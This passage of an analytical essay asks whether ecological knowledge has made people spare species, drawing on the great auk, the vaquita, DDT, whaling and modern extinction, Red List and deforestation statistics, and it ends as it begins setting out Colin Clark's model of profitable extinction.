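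The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, was disappearing while these men wrote. Crews had been killing auks for meat, oil and feathers on Funk Island, off Newfoundland. In 1785 the trader George Cartwright warned that the birds would soon be almost gone unless the killing stopped. By the 1830s the last known colony was on Eldey, a rock off Iceland.

At this point, knowing that the great auk was rare made things worse for it. Museums and private collectors wanted a skin or an egg before the birds were gone, and dealers paid Icelandic fishermen to fetch them. Dozens of birds from Eldey ended up in collections. In June 1844 a boat's crew killed the last pair known to have been caught there, found one cracked egg, and sold the two birds for about £9. The buyers could have saved those birds by not buying them, and would have lost only specimens for their collections. They are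 partly excused because feather hunters had already caused most of the decline, and nobody knew that these were the last two on Eldey.

Nobody in Britain knew that the great auk was extinct when the ornithologists Alfred Newton and John Wolley sailed to Iceland in 1858, hoping to see living birds. Bad weather kept them off Eldey for about two months, so they interviewed the men who had hunted there. Wolley died the following year, and in 1861 Newton published an account of their inquiry, in which he still allowed that a few birds might survive. Gísli Pálsson argues in *The Last of Its Kind* (2024) that the experience helped Newton see extinction as something people were causing in their own time and could prevent. Newton went on to campaign for a law to protect British seabirds in the breeding season, which Parliament passed in 1869. Collectors responded differently to the same facts, and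 in 1894 one of them paid 300 guineas for a single great auk egg.

### When scientists could count the last survivors

By the twenty-first century, biologists could follow a species almost to its last individual. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny bat from an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, had been declining since at least the 1990s. Possible causes included introduced predators and disease, but nobody was sure. In January 2009 researchers thought that as few as 20 remained and urged the government to capture some for breeding. The environment minister approved an attempt in July. The team reached the island in August but failed to catch the only bat it heard, whose last recorded call was on 26 August.

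*Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin et al., 2012) compares this with the case of the orange-bellied parrot, which breeds in Tasmania and winters on the Australian mainland. In 2010 the parrot's recovery team concluded that it could be extinct in the wild within five years, and quickly took young birds from the wild to strengthen a captive flock. The wild population fell to 17 in 2016, but the team released captive-bred birds, and about 70 birds returned to the breeding ground in 2021.

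Both teams of scientists knew that their species was close to extinction. Martin and colleagues attribute much of the difference in outcome to authority, since the people who understood the parrot's situation could act on it, while those who understood the bat's had to wait for somebody else. The comparison is imperfect because keepers had been breeding the parrot since the 1980s and nobody had bred the bat. But that also favours acting early, since people can only learn to breed an animal while some are still alive. Trying with the bat would have required an expedition and a small captive colony, with no guarantee of success.

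Hunters had wiped out the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, in the wild by the 1970s, but a captive herd allowed breeders to return it to the Arabian Peninsula. More than 1,200 mature animals now live wild there, according to Nitnaware in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*.

Captivity has not worked for the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in Mexico's Upper Gulf of California. In 2017 a team caught an adult female, but she died within hours and they abandoned the attempt. The vaquita therefore has to survive in the sea, where people know that its main danger is drowning in gillnets. These are walls of mesh that fishermen set for shrimp and for totoaba, a large fish whose swim bladder sells for up to $10,000 in Asia.

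Martinez and Morland (2026), in *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area*, give the latest estimate as 7 to 10 vaquitas in 2025, down from about 600 in 1997. Observers had three brief sightings during a 2026 training campaign, but Carrasco (2026), in *Conanp reporta avistamiento de tres vaquitas marinas; no pudieron fotografiarlas*, reports that rough weather prevented them from taking photographs. The sightings confirm that some vaquitas are alive, but they aren't a new count.

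In October 2026 the Mexican government cut the area where it bans gillnets by 86%, from roughly 11,000 square kilometres to 1,562. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the change would protect wildlife while helping fishermen make a better living. Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, a leading vaquita expert, hopes it will concentrate enforcement where vaquitas are, because the old area included large stretches with no recent records of them. The biologist Gerardo Ceballos thinks the government gave in to fishing interests without the means to enforce even the smaller ban.

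Rojas-Bracho's argument is reasonable if the government enforces the ban that remains, but the government's record gives grounds for doubt. Under the international treaty on wildlife trade, Mexico had promised to have a system for tracking small boats running by May 2024. *Ni para cuándo comience a operar monitoreo de embarcaciones menores* (Méndez, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the system still had no start date. *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026), from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, says that the government never fully applied its 2020 rules, and that scientists have repeatedly seen vaquitas outside the only zone where it enforces the ban.

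The government cited its patrols, telling treaty members that officials had made more than 800 checks on small boats in 2026, according to Cuarto Poder's *Presentan acciones para proteger a la vaquita marina*. That figure doesn't measure how many nets stayed in the water.

Everyone with power over the vaquita's future knows that gillnets are killing it. Ceballos says protecting it would take very little public money. But a fisherman who gives up his gillnet may lose much of his income, and a government that forces him to must compensate him or face his anger. Rojas-Bracho thinks the few surviving vaquitas could still rebuild the population if people stopped killing them.

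### When published knowledge helps poachers

Great auk collectors needed fishermen to tell them where the birds were. Today, dealers in rare pets can learn where to find a new species from the scientific paper that describes it, because biologists usually publish the location so that others can check their work.

*Scientific description can imperil wildlife* (Stuart et al., 2006) gives examples of species harmed after scientists described them. After a cave gecko from southern China was described in 1999, collectors wiped it out at the place where the original specimens were found. A turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti, named in 1994, came close to extinction in the wild because of demand from the pet trade. Dealers used accurate information for trade, so the harm could happen without the biologists being careless or the dealers being ignorant.

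In 2017 the ecologists David Lindenmayer and Ben Scheele urged colleagues not to publish the locations of some rare species. Andrew Lowe and others replied that planners need this information to avoid building on a rare animal's habitat, and recommended publishing it with safeguards. Both sides have a point, because published locations can help both collectors and planners. Biologists lose very little by withholding a location when collectors are the main danger, but withholding it could be disastrous when the main danger is construction.

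### DDT and the birds of prey

New knowledge about the insecticide DDT led to the rescue of peregrine falcons. The discovery began around 1960, when British owners of racing pigeons complained that there were too many peregrines. The biologist Derek Ratcliffe organised a survey to check and found that the birds were disappearing from much of the country.

Ratcliffe had also noticed that many nests contained broken eggs. To find out whether the shells had changed, he needed eggs from before the problem began, and egg collectors had thousands of them. He weighed and measured the shells and reported in 1967 that they had suddenly become thinner around 1947, soon after farmers began using DDT. This evidence helped save the peregrine, although egg collecting had earlier helped drive the great auk to extinction.

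American researchers found the same thinning in their own collections. Timing alone could not prove the cause, so other researchers fed captive birds DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down. These birds also laid eggs with thinner shells. DDE builds up along the food chain, from insects and fish to the birds that eat them, so hawks and eagles suffered more than sparrows. In Britain, related insecticides such as dieldrin also killed adult birds.

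The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, about five years after Ratcliffe's paper. The decision lay with one official, William Ruckelshaus, head of the new Environmental Protection Agency, who imposed the ban even though a hearing examiner had recommended against it. Biologists also bred peregrines in captivity and released thousands. In 1963 observers knew of only 417 pairs of bald eagles nesting in the United States outside Alaska. By 2007 there were nearly 10,000, and the government took the species off its endangered list.

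Several things made this easier than saving the vaquita. Farmers could switch to other insecticides, and American use of DDT had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 12 million in the early 1970s, partly because insects had become resistant. People also feared for their own health, and the bald eagle was a national symbol, so kindness to birds was only one motive. But the research was essential, because nobody could have linked DDT to broken falcon eggs just by watching the birds.

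### Whaling

Commercial whaling provides a much larger test of the effect of knowledge, spanning most of a century. *Emptying the Oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) puts the industry's total catch between 1900 and 1999 at nearly 2.9 million whales, about 2 million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. Steam-powered boats and explosive harpoons had enabled whalers to kill the fastest species. From the 1920s, factory ships could haul whales up a ramp and process them at sea, so companies no longer needed a shore station, where a government could license and tax them.

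As whalers killed more whales, biologists learned more about them. In 1925 Britain began the Discovery Investigations, a long research programme on Antarctic whales that it funded with a tax on whale oil. Biologists opened carcasses at the whaling stations to learn how fast the animals grew and bred, and shot numbered metal darts into living whales to find out where they went. They had good reason to worry about overhunting, since whalers killed more than 29,000 blue whales in the Antarctic in the 1930–31 season alone.

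In 1946 the whaling nations signed a convention that set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The convention's stated purpose was to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. Members could change the rules by a three-quarters majority, but a change did not bind any government that objected in time. The countries that profited from whaling therefore decided whether to limit it.

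The Antarctic catch limit was 16,000 "blue whale units" a year, about two-thirds of the average catch before the war. One unit was a blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, in rough proportion to the oil they produced. There was no separate limit for any species. Crews that had killed most of the blue whales could continue profitably by hunting fin whales, and would still kill any blue whale they came across, because one chase brought in a whole unit. The limit also applied to all the fleets together, so each company raced to catch as much as it could before the total was reached, and had little reason to spare a whale that a rival would take.

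During the 1950s most of the commission's scientific advisers came to believe that the limit was too high. They couldn't prove it conclusively, because whales were hard to count in the open ocean and the catch figures could be interpreted in more than one way. The Dutch biologist E. J. Slijper insisted the evidence of decline was inadequate, and his government, which supported a national whaling fleet, opposed cuts. The commission lowered the limit only to 14,500 units, then raised it back to 15,000. When the Netherlands and Norway left in a dispute over shares of the catch, the remaining members suspended the limit for two seasons.

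To get a more authoritative answer, the commission had agreed in 1960 to appoint three experts in population mathematics, all from countries without an Antarctic whaling fleet. It promised to bring its catch limits into line with their findings by July 1964. The experts, Douglas Chapman, Radway Allen and Sidney Holt, used records of how many whales the fleets caught for a given amount of hunting. If catches fall while the amount of hunting stays the same, there are probably fewer whales.

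Their 1963 report called for a complete halt to killing blue whales and humpbacks, a steep cut in the fin whale catch, and separate limits for each species in place of the blue whale unit. The commission had set a limit of 10,000 units for 1963–64. The experts predicted that the fleets would not find enough whales to reach it, and the fleets took about 8,400.

After that, nobody at the meetings could reasonably claim not to know. Yet when the July 1964 deadline came, the commission could not agree on a limit for the next season. Its scientists had advised 4,000 units, but the whaling countries set their own limit of 8,000 and caught about 7,000. The commission did not cut the limit to 4,500 until 1965, and it kept the blue whale unit until 1972. Branch and colleagues (2004) later estimated that the number of Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 before whaling to about 360 in 1973.

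Scientists knew that whales were in danger, but governments had the power to limit the catch, and several of them had whaling companies with expensive fleets that were of little use for anything else. Cutting the catch would have left ships idle and ended jobs immediately, while whales would have become more numerous only decades later. Even with that prospect, some companies had sound financial reasons to keep killing them.

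The Soviet whaling industry had no shareholders, but it also ignored what its scientists knew. Its fleets had production targets to meet, and they secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than the government reported. In the Southern Hemisphere they killed more than 48,000 humpbacks but reported only 2,710. Soviet biologists on the ships recorded the true numbers, and some protested to the fisheries ministry, which ignored them and kept the figures secret. Several scientists hid copies of the records, and Alexey Yablokov made the deception public in the 1990s. Until then, the commission's advisers had been working with false Soviet data.

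The moratorium resulted from changes in both who voted and what people knew. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released a record of humpback songs that sold very widely, and campaigners made whales a symbol of the environmental movement. A United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling in 1972. The commission voted it down, and its scientists advised that a ban covering every species was not scientifically justified because some populations were still large. They preferred a separate limit for each population. The commission adopted such a system in the mid-1970s, but it required estimates of whale numbers that scientists often could not supply.

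Only 14 governments had taken part in the 1972 vote. Over the next decade many countries with no whaling industry joined, and in July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Most of the governments in favour lost nothing by the decision. Britain and the Netherlands had given up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s, when there were too few whales left to make it worthwhile. Some supporters wanted a pause until the science improved, while others thought killing whales was wrong in itself. The second group were being kind in the strict sense, since they wanted to protect even the species that whalers could have hunted sustainably.

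Most countries have kept to the ban, but not all. Norway used its right to object and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It continued to hunt under an exemption for scientific research, then left the commission in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters.

Many whale populations have recovered where the killing stopped. Zerbini and colleagues (2019) estimated that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell to about 450 in the 1950s and have since grown to about 25,000, close to their number before whaling. Antarctic blue whales are increasing but are still at a tiny fraction of their former number. North Atlantic right whales have been legally protected from whalers since 1935, yet only about 380 were alive in 2024, because ships hit them and fishing gear entangles them.

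The most recent good news is about the sei whale, which whalers hunted most heavily after they had depleted the larger species. In December 2026, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) moved it from Endangered to Vulnerable on the Red List, its register of extinction risk. According to Nitnaware, the IUCN estimates that the number of mature animals has tripled, from about 15,000 in the mid-1970s to about 45,000, and credits international protection for the increase. Euronews' *'Conservation works'* (2026) took its headline from the same update.

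The headline is fair, but a species classed as Vulnerable is still threatened. The sei whale population may be 50% to 70% below its 1956 level, which would mean there were between 90,000 and 150,000 mature whales that year. The commission already existed then and had scientific advisers, and the heaviest hunting of sei whales came later.

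## Has the loss of species and habitat slowed as ecological science has grown?

The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel coined the word "ecology" in 1866, but the subject took almost half a century to become a profession. British scientists founded the world's first ecological society in 1913, and Americans followed two years later. The IUCN dates from 1948 and started its Red List in 1964. The professional society for conservation biology, which uses ecology and genetics to prevent extinctions, formed in 1985 and launched a journal in 1987.

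Research then accumulated quickly. *Q&A: Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* (2012) cites a count of 2,700 papers published in two leading conservation journals over 15 years. Of these, 69% were about vertebrates, and four-fifths of the vertebrate papers were about birds and mammals. More than half of the research therefore covered just those two groups, which contain about 17,000 species. Only 11% of the papers were about invertebrates, which include most known animals, and a third of those were about butterflies and moths.

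By December 2026 the Red List covered 180,090 species, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). More than 50,000 of these are trees, and BGCI's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026) reports that about 95% of countries and territories now have assessments for more than 80% of their native tree species. The list covers only about 9% of the roughly two million species scientists have named.

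If ecological knowledge leads to restraint, losses of species and habitat should have slowed as it grew. Some have slowed and others haven't, and a few of the best-known figures don't measure what people think they do.

### How to calculate an extinction rate

Losing ten species matters more if there were only a hundred to begin with, and more if it happens in a year than in a century. Biologists allow for both by dividing the number of extinctions by the number of species-years, where one species observed for one year is one species-year:

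extinctions per million species-years = extinctions ÷ (species × years) × 1,000,000

*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (2020) gives about 5,700 living mammal species and 80 mammal extinctions since the year 1500. Over 520 years, 5,700 species add up to about 2.96 million species-years, so the rate is about 27 extinctions per million species-years.

The natural or "background" rate, before people had much effect, was probably between 0.1 and 1, according to estimates in *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* (2025). At the top of that range, about three mammal species would have died out since 1500. The actual rate was between 27 and 270 times the background rate.

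The same paper cites much higher figures, including 243 for mammals since 1900 and 150 to 260 for species in general over the past 500 years. It cites only 18 to 26 for plants. Differences in method explain some of this spread. Counting each species only from the year scientists first described it gives fewer species-years, so the same number of extinctions produces a higher rate. Including species that are probably extinct but not officially declared so also raises the rate.

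The extinction rate also depends on the length of the period measured. If one mammal species dies out this year and no others follow for nine years, the rate is about 175 for the year but 17.5 for the decade. Background rates come from fossils and are averaged over millions of years, which smooths out such spikes. Comparing them with rates from a few decades with many extinctions can therefore exaggerate the difference.

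*Q&A* gives a simpler check. Over the past century, people have documented the loss of roughly one bird or mammal species a year. Those two groups contain about 16,900 species, so the rate is about 59 extinctions per million species per year. At that rate, an average species would last about 17,000 years, compared with perhaps one to ten million years without people.

### The dispute over acceleration

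All of these rates are far above the background rate, but that doesn't show whether they are still rising. In their 2023 paper *Mutilation of the tree of life via mass extinction of animal genera*, the biologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued that losses are accelerating rapidly. They counted losses of whole genera, which are groups of closely related species, such as the one that contains horses, asses and zebras. They found that 73 genera of land vertebrates had died out since 1500, about 35 times as many as expected at the background rate. They warned that a mass extinction could bring down civilisation.

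In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) checked this claim against a much wider range of life. They used IUCN Red List data on 163,022 species in 22,760 genera, and counted a genus as extinct only if every described species was extinct. They found 102 extinct genera, 90 of animals and 12 of plants, or 0.45% of the total. Birds and mammals accounted for 58 of them. Most of the extinct genera had contained only one species, and 76% had lived only on islands, although islands have about 20% of plant and animal species.

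They then dated each loss by the decade in which the genus was last recorded. Losses were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s and have generally fallen since, although mammal losses peaked later, in the 1930s. Their statistical test of the decline starts at the worst decades, which would make almost any series slope downwards. But the decline has lasted a century, so it is hard to dismiss as an effect of the starting point.

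The two pairs of researchers disagree partly because they presented the numbers differently. Ceballos and Ehrlich looked at the running total of extinctions, which can never fall. If a group loses 10 genera in one period, 20 in the next and 15 in the one after, the running total goes from 10 to 30 to 45, even though losses slowed in the last period. Ceballos and Ehrlich also grouped losses by century. Wiens and Saban agree that the twentieth century was the worst overall, but one of its worst decades was its first, so a single total for the century doesn't show the improvement that followed.

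Wiens and Saban have the better case about the past hundred years. But Ceballos and Ehrlich also looked ahead, and calculated that if every endangered genus vanished by 2100, the extinction rate would reach 354 times the background rate. A fall since 1910 doesn't rule that out, because it depends on what people do. Wiens and Saban also expect that many more genera could die out. They think people should prevent every extinction they would otherwise cause, because living things have value in themselves, including those whose loss wouldn't affect humans.

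Saban and Wiens also studied 912 individual plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* that losses of plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders) peaked about a century ago and have since declined.

The causes have changed too. Most of the extinct species lived on islands, where people brought rats, pigs, goats and other animals that ate them or competed with them. Most species in danger today live on continents and are losing their habitat. Wiens concludes that past extinctions are a poor guide to future ones. This undermines alarming forecasts that extend the old trend, but it also means the recent improvement may not continue.

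### Reasons why extinctions might appear to slow

Wiens and Saban credit some of the slowdown to conservation, especially of birds and mammals. But losses would also fall if the most vulnerable species had already died out. For example, if rats reached an island with 60 kinds of ground-nesting bird that could not survive them and 40 other kinds that could, they might kill off all 60 in the first century. There would then be no extinctions in the second century, even if the islanders had done nothing about the rats.

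Delays in declaring species extinct have a similar effect. The Wildlife Society's *Half of world's bird species in decline* reports that the IUCN declared the slender-billed curlew and the Christmas Island shrew extinct in October 2025, though observers had last confirmed the curlew in 1995 and the shrew in 1985. A species that died out in 2015 may not join the list for decades, so recent totals are probably too low. Losses among the 37 genera that the IUCN calls "possibly extinct" peaked in the 1960s, which supports this concern. But when Wiens and Saban added these genera to the confirmed losses, the worst decades were still the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s. They also doubt that delay alone could explain a decline in extinctions lasting more than a hundred years.

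Most species have never been assessed. The IUCN has assessed about 32% of plant genera, 10% of mollusc genera and only 3% of arthropod genera. If unassessed insects have died out as often as assessed ones, about 139 more insect genera are extinct, more than the 102 known losses in all groups combined. Wiens and Saban think this estimate is probably too high because assessors seem to have sought out extinct insects. In 32 insect genera, every species the IUCN had assessed was extinct, although other species in the genus were alive. But some species must also have died out before any scientist saw them, so no list can include them.

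The most serious reason for caution is extinction debt, meaning extinctions that past damage has made likely but that have not yet happened. The ecologist David Tilman and colleagues introduced the term in 1994 in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*. When people clear most of a forest, few species disappear at once. Many survive in the remaining patches in populations too small to last, and die out over the following decades through inbreeding, disease or a run of bad years.

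Ecologists often estimate extinction debt with a rule of thumb called the species–area relationship. If a share *A* of the original habitat remains, a share of roughly *A*^*z* of its species will survive in the long run, where *z* is often about 0.25. Suppose people clear 90% of a forest that has 100 species found nowhere else. The formula gives 0.1^0.25, or 0.56, so about 56 species would survive and 44 would eventually die out.

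Brooks, Pimm and Oyugi (1999) studied birds in fragments of Kenya's Kakamega Forest to estimate how long this takes. They calculated that a fragment of about 1,000 hectares takes around 50 years to lose half of the species it will eventually lose. At that pace, the imaginary forest would lose 22 species in the first 50 years and 11 in the next 50, so extinctions would halve even if no one saved any species.

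*Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (He and Hubbell, 2011) argues that the usual calculation overestimates the extinction debt. A surveyor counts a species after finding one individual, but people exterminate it only when they destroy the habitat of the last individual, which normally means clearing a larger area. The debt may therefore be smaller than the formula suggests, but it is still real, and the delay before these species die out gives conservationists time to restore habitat.

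### What an average fall of 73% means

A species can lose almost all of its members without affecting the extinction rate, so biologists also track how many animals there are. The best-known measure is the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London runs with the conservation charity WWF. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains the latest edition, which covers 35,803 populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. A population usually means the members of one species in one place. Between 1970 and 2022 these populations shrank by an average of 73%.

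Of the populations in the index, 50% declined, 43% grew and 7% were stable. News reports often wrongly take the 73% figure to mean that the world has lost 73% of its wildlife, or that 73% of species are declining.

These figures are compatible because of the kind of average involved. For each population, researchers work out how its size changed over time, then combine the results using a geometric mean. In its simplest form, this means multiplying together the shares that remain and taking the root, which is the cube root if there are three populations. One population that doubles then exactly cancels out another that halves. Here are three invented populations:

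| Population | Animals in 1970 | Animals in 2022 | Remaining, as a multiple of 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs in a mountain valley | 1,000 | 15 | 0.015 |
| Geese on a coast | 100,000 | 130,000 | 1.3 |
| Lizards on a heath | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Multiplying 0.015 by 1.3 and by 1.0 gives 0.0195, and the cube root of that is about 0.27. The average population is therefore down by 73%. Yet only one of the three declined, and the total number of animals rose by 28%, from 102,000 to 131,015, because geese were so much more numerous than frogs. (The real calculation also gives some groups and regions more weight than others.)

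A few severe declines can therefore dominate the average trend in wildlife populations. Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, found that removing fewer than 3% of the populations from an earlier dataset turned an average decline of more than half into an increase. Those populations did collapse, so leaving them out doesn't mean that wildlife is doing better. But the result suggests looking for severe local problems rather than assuming that wildlife is declining everywhere at the same rate.

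The 1970 starting point also affects the result. Whalers had already killed most of the world's humpbacks by then, so the recovery since 1970 counts as growth, while the much larger earlier loss doesn't count.

Comparing successive editions of the index can't show whether the decline is speeding up. The 2022 edition reported an average fall of 69%, and the 2024 and 2026 editions both reported 73%. Ritchie explains that almost none of this change happened in the last few years. Researchers had added some populations to the index and removed others, which changed the estimates all the way back to 1970. The 2026 edition has 38% more African species than the 2024 edition.

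### More threatened species, or more assessments?

A similar problem affects the Red List. In December 2026 the IUCN classed 50,633 species as threatened, meaning vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered. The Serbian news item *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* ("Number of species threatened with extinction has grown by 10,000 in five years", 2026) compares this with 40,084 in 2021.

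Both numbers are correct, but the IUCN assessed tens of thousands more species over those years, and some of them were bound to be in danger. The totals for December 2019 come from KajoMag's *Guam Rail and other recent species recoveries you should know about*, those for 2020 from Discover Wildlife's *European bison sees conservation success, yet 31 other species declared Extinct*, and those for 2025 from IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025).

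| Date | Species assessed | Threatened species | Share threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 112,432 | 30,178 | 26.8% |
| December 2020 | 128,918 | 35,765 | 27.7% |
| October 2025 | 172,620 | 48,646 | 28.2% |
| December 2026 | 180,090 | 50,633 | 28.1% |

The number of threatened species rose by about 20,500 in seven years. If the share of assessed species that were threatened had stayed at 26.8%, the extra assessments alone would have added about 18,200. The other 2,300 reflect a slightly higher share, which doesn't prove that species are doing worse, because the mix of species assessed has changed. The IUCN has added many trees, for example, and reported in 2024 that 38% of the tree species it had assessed were threatened. The December 2026 update included the first comprehensive assessment of freshwater snails, mussels and other molluscs, and 44% of those were threatened.

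Researchers have to follow the same species over time to find out whether they are really declining. The IUCN separates category changes caused by a real change in a species' situation from corrections due to better information. The December 2019 update contained 73 real declines and 10 real improvements. The latest update contained the good news about sei whales, but the IUCN also moved the Sulawesi babirusa, an Indonesian wild pig, from Vulnerable to Critically Endangered as African swine fever spread.

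The Red List Index combines these real changes for groups that the IUCN has assessed more than once. The United Nations estimates that the index worsened by about 12% between 1993 and 2024. The IUCN's estimate of the share of bird species in decline also rose, from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. It has assessed almost every bird species for decades, so newly assessed species can't explain much of the rise. Better maps of forest loss may have revealed some declines that assessors had missed, but many of these birds really are losing habitat.

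### Forests and wetlands

Habitat loss is now the main danger to species on land, so its trend may be a better guide to the future than past extinctions. People have been clearing forest since they began farming. In *Deforestation and Forest Loss* (2021), Ritchie and Max Roser estimate that the world has lost about a third of its forest, roughly two billion hectares, since the last ice age. Half of that loss took place over the ten thousand years before 1900, and the other half in the century that followed, with its machinery and rapid population growth.

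More recently, clearing has slowed. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles figures from national governments, and its *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025* estimates that forest clearing fell 38%, from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 10.9 million a year between 2015 and 2025.

Even when yearly losses fall, forests keep shrinking until the losses reach zero. Suppose a country has 1,000 square kilometres of old forest and clears 20 a year for a decade, then 10 a year for the next decade, then 5 a year for the third. The yearly loss halves each time, but the forest still shrinks to 800, then 700, then 650 square kilometres. At the actual rate of 10.9 million hectares a year, ten years of loss covers an area about twice the size of France.

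New forest offsets part of this. After subtracting natural regrowth and planting, the FAO puts the net loss at 4.1 million hectares a year, compared with 10.7 million in the 1990s. The net figure may be useful for assessing timber supply or carbon storage, but it can be very misleading about wildlife, because a young eucalyptus plantation cannot support most of the species that lived in an ancient rainforest.

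The trend looks worse for tropical primary forest, which is mature natural forest that people have not recently cleared and is especially rich in species. According to the World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Slowed in 2025, but Fire is a Growing Threat*, the world lost 4.3 million hectares of it in 2025. That was 36% less than in 2024, when extreme fires helped push the loss to a record, but still 46% more than a decade earlier.

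The two organisations measure different things. The FAO counts forest of every kind that people have converted to another use. The World Resources Institute uses satellite data from the University of Maryland, which show the loss of tree cover from any cause, including fires in forests that may grow back. So the world can clear less land overall while losing more of its richest forest. One good year after a record bad one is also weak evidence of a trend.

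Figures for wetlands are less reliable. *Extensive global wetland loss over the past three centuries* (Fluet-Chouinard and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs where people drained land for crops, towns and other uses. It estimates that the world has lost 3.4 million square kilometres of inland wetland since 1700, about 21% of the total, with heavy losses in Europe, the United States and China. The *Global Wetland Outlook 2025*, from the secretariat of the international wetlands treaty, gives a loss of 22% since 1970 alone and a continuing decline of about 0.5% a year. Its definition is much broader and includes lakes, seagrass beds and coral reefs, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict, and neither suggests that the losses have stopped.

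Outside islands, most of the extinct genera that Wiens and Saban found had lived in fresh water. The IUCN reports that 2.2% of freshwater molluscs are extinct, compared with 0.4% of other freshwater animals. These animals are also among the least studied in conservation journals.

### Forest regrowth at home and clearing abroad

Forests have expanded in much of Europe and parts of the United States, which are also among the places with the most ecologists. This may not show that knowledge leads to restraint, because a country can let its own forest grow back while buying food from places that are losing forest.

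A rich country might retire 100 square kilometres of poor farmland and let trees return. Its people would eat as much as before, so they would import beef and soya from a tropical country, where farmers would clear 80 square kilometres of rainforest to supply them. National statistics would attribute the new forest to the rich country and the clearing to the tropical one. The world's forest area would grow by 20 square kilometres, but the new woodland would have far fewer species than the lost rainforest.

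In *Deforestation displaced*, Pendrill and colleagues (2019) estimated that in countries where forests were growing back, imports linked to clearing elsewhere cancelled out about a third of the gain. Higher crop yields probably explain part of the remaining two-thirds, because farmers who grow more on each hectare can leave poorer land alone.

The harm that clearing does to species also depends on where it happens. Wiebe and Wilcove (2025), in *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation*, examined 24 wealthy countries between 2001 and 2015. They combined trade records with maps of forest loss and of the ranges of forest-dwelling birds, mammals and reptiles. Consumption in these countries accounted for about 13% of the range that such species lost worldwide to deforestation. On average, each country's effect on species abroad was 15 times its effect at home.

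Few shoppers know where the soya fed to their chicken was grown, so they aren't knowingly destroying a rainforest. But researchers can now trace much of this trade, and governments can read their findings. A country that protects its own forests but doesn't check how its imports were produced has moved some of the harm abroad, where its voters don't see it.

### Science and losses on the same timeline

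Genera disappeared fastest from the 1870s to the 1900s, before the first ecological society was founded in 1913. Conservation biology became a profession some 75 years after losses had started to fall. Professional ecology therefore can't have started the decline in losses, although it may well have helped to prolong it. Useful knowledge existed earlier, since naturalists such as Alfred Newton already knew enough to campaign for protection in the nineteenth century. That knowledge may have helped to slow the losses, but the islands were also running out of vulnerable species at about the same time, and the extinction series alone can't separate the two explanations.

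The slowdown in deforestation fits the timing better, since it came after conservation biology was established and satellites had made clearing visible. But crop yields, incomes, city populations and forest laws also changed over those decades, and any of them might have reduced clearing even if no one had studied ecology.

Harm per unit of power has clearly fallen, if we use population as a measure of power. The FAO's figures imply that people cleared about 31 square metres of forest per person per year in the 1990s and about 14 in the decade to 2025. Total clearing fell by a smaller proportion because the population grew. This improvement fits the view that knowledge tends to make people kinder, but it also fits the view that better fertiliser was responsible.

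Science also changes the figures that people use to judge its effects. Biologists find more threatened species when they assess more species, so a low count can reflect a lack of study. When they survey more of Africa, the Living Planet Index changes all the way back to 1970.

Together, these trends count against the idea that knowledge guarantees kindness. Researchers map tropical forest loss every year and its main causes are familiar, yet people still cleared or burned millions of hectares in 2025. But global totals combine the decisions of ecologists, ministers, ranchers and families with no other way to earn a living, and the people who understand the damage best are seldom the ones clearing the land. The totals therefore can't show how often people who know the consequences and are free to stop continue because it is profitable.

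## Can it pay a fully informed owner to destroy a species?

The whaling companies had two excuses. Rival fleets would probably kill any whale that one crew spared, and for years scientists could not prove how fast the populations were shrinking. A single owner with perfect information would have had neither. In a 1962 study of Pacific halibut, the economists James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a private owner would never push a fish population below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however little the owner cared about the future.

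Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, disagreed. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, Clark (1973) treated an animal population as an investment and asked when the most profitable plan is to kill them all. The owner in the model knows how many animals there are, how fast they breed and what they will sell for, so the model can be used to test whether better information alone protects a species. Clark's two papers on the subject that year attracted considerable attention, but many economists regarded the result as a curiosity, according to Munro and Sumaila (2015) in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*.

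### Whales as an investment

Let *x* be the stock, meaning the number of whales alive. Without hunting, it grows each year by

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

where *K* is the largest number the ocean can support and *r* is the growth rate when whales are few and food is plentiful. Growth is zero when there are no whales to breed, and zero again when the ocean is full. It is highest at K/2, where the owner could take the largest catch for ever.

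Each whale sells for a price *p*. The discount rate *d* is the yearly rate at which the owner marks down future gains. At 5%, $100 due in fifty years is worth about $9 today. An owner who could earn 5% on a safe investment would use roughly that rate.

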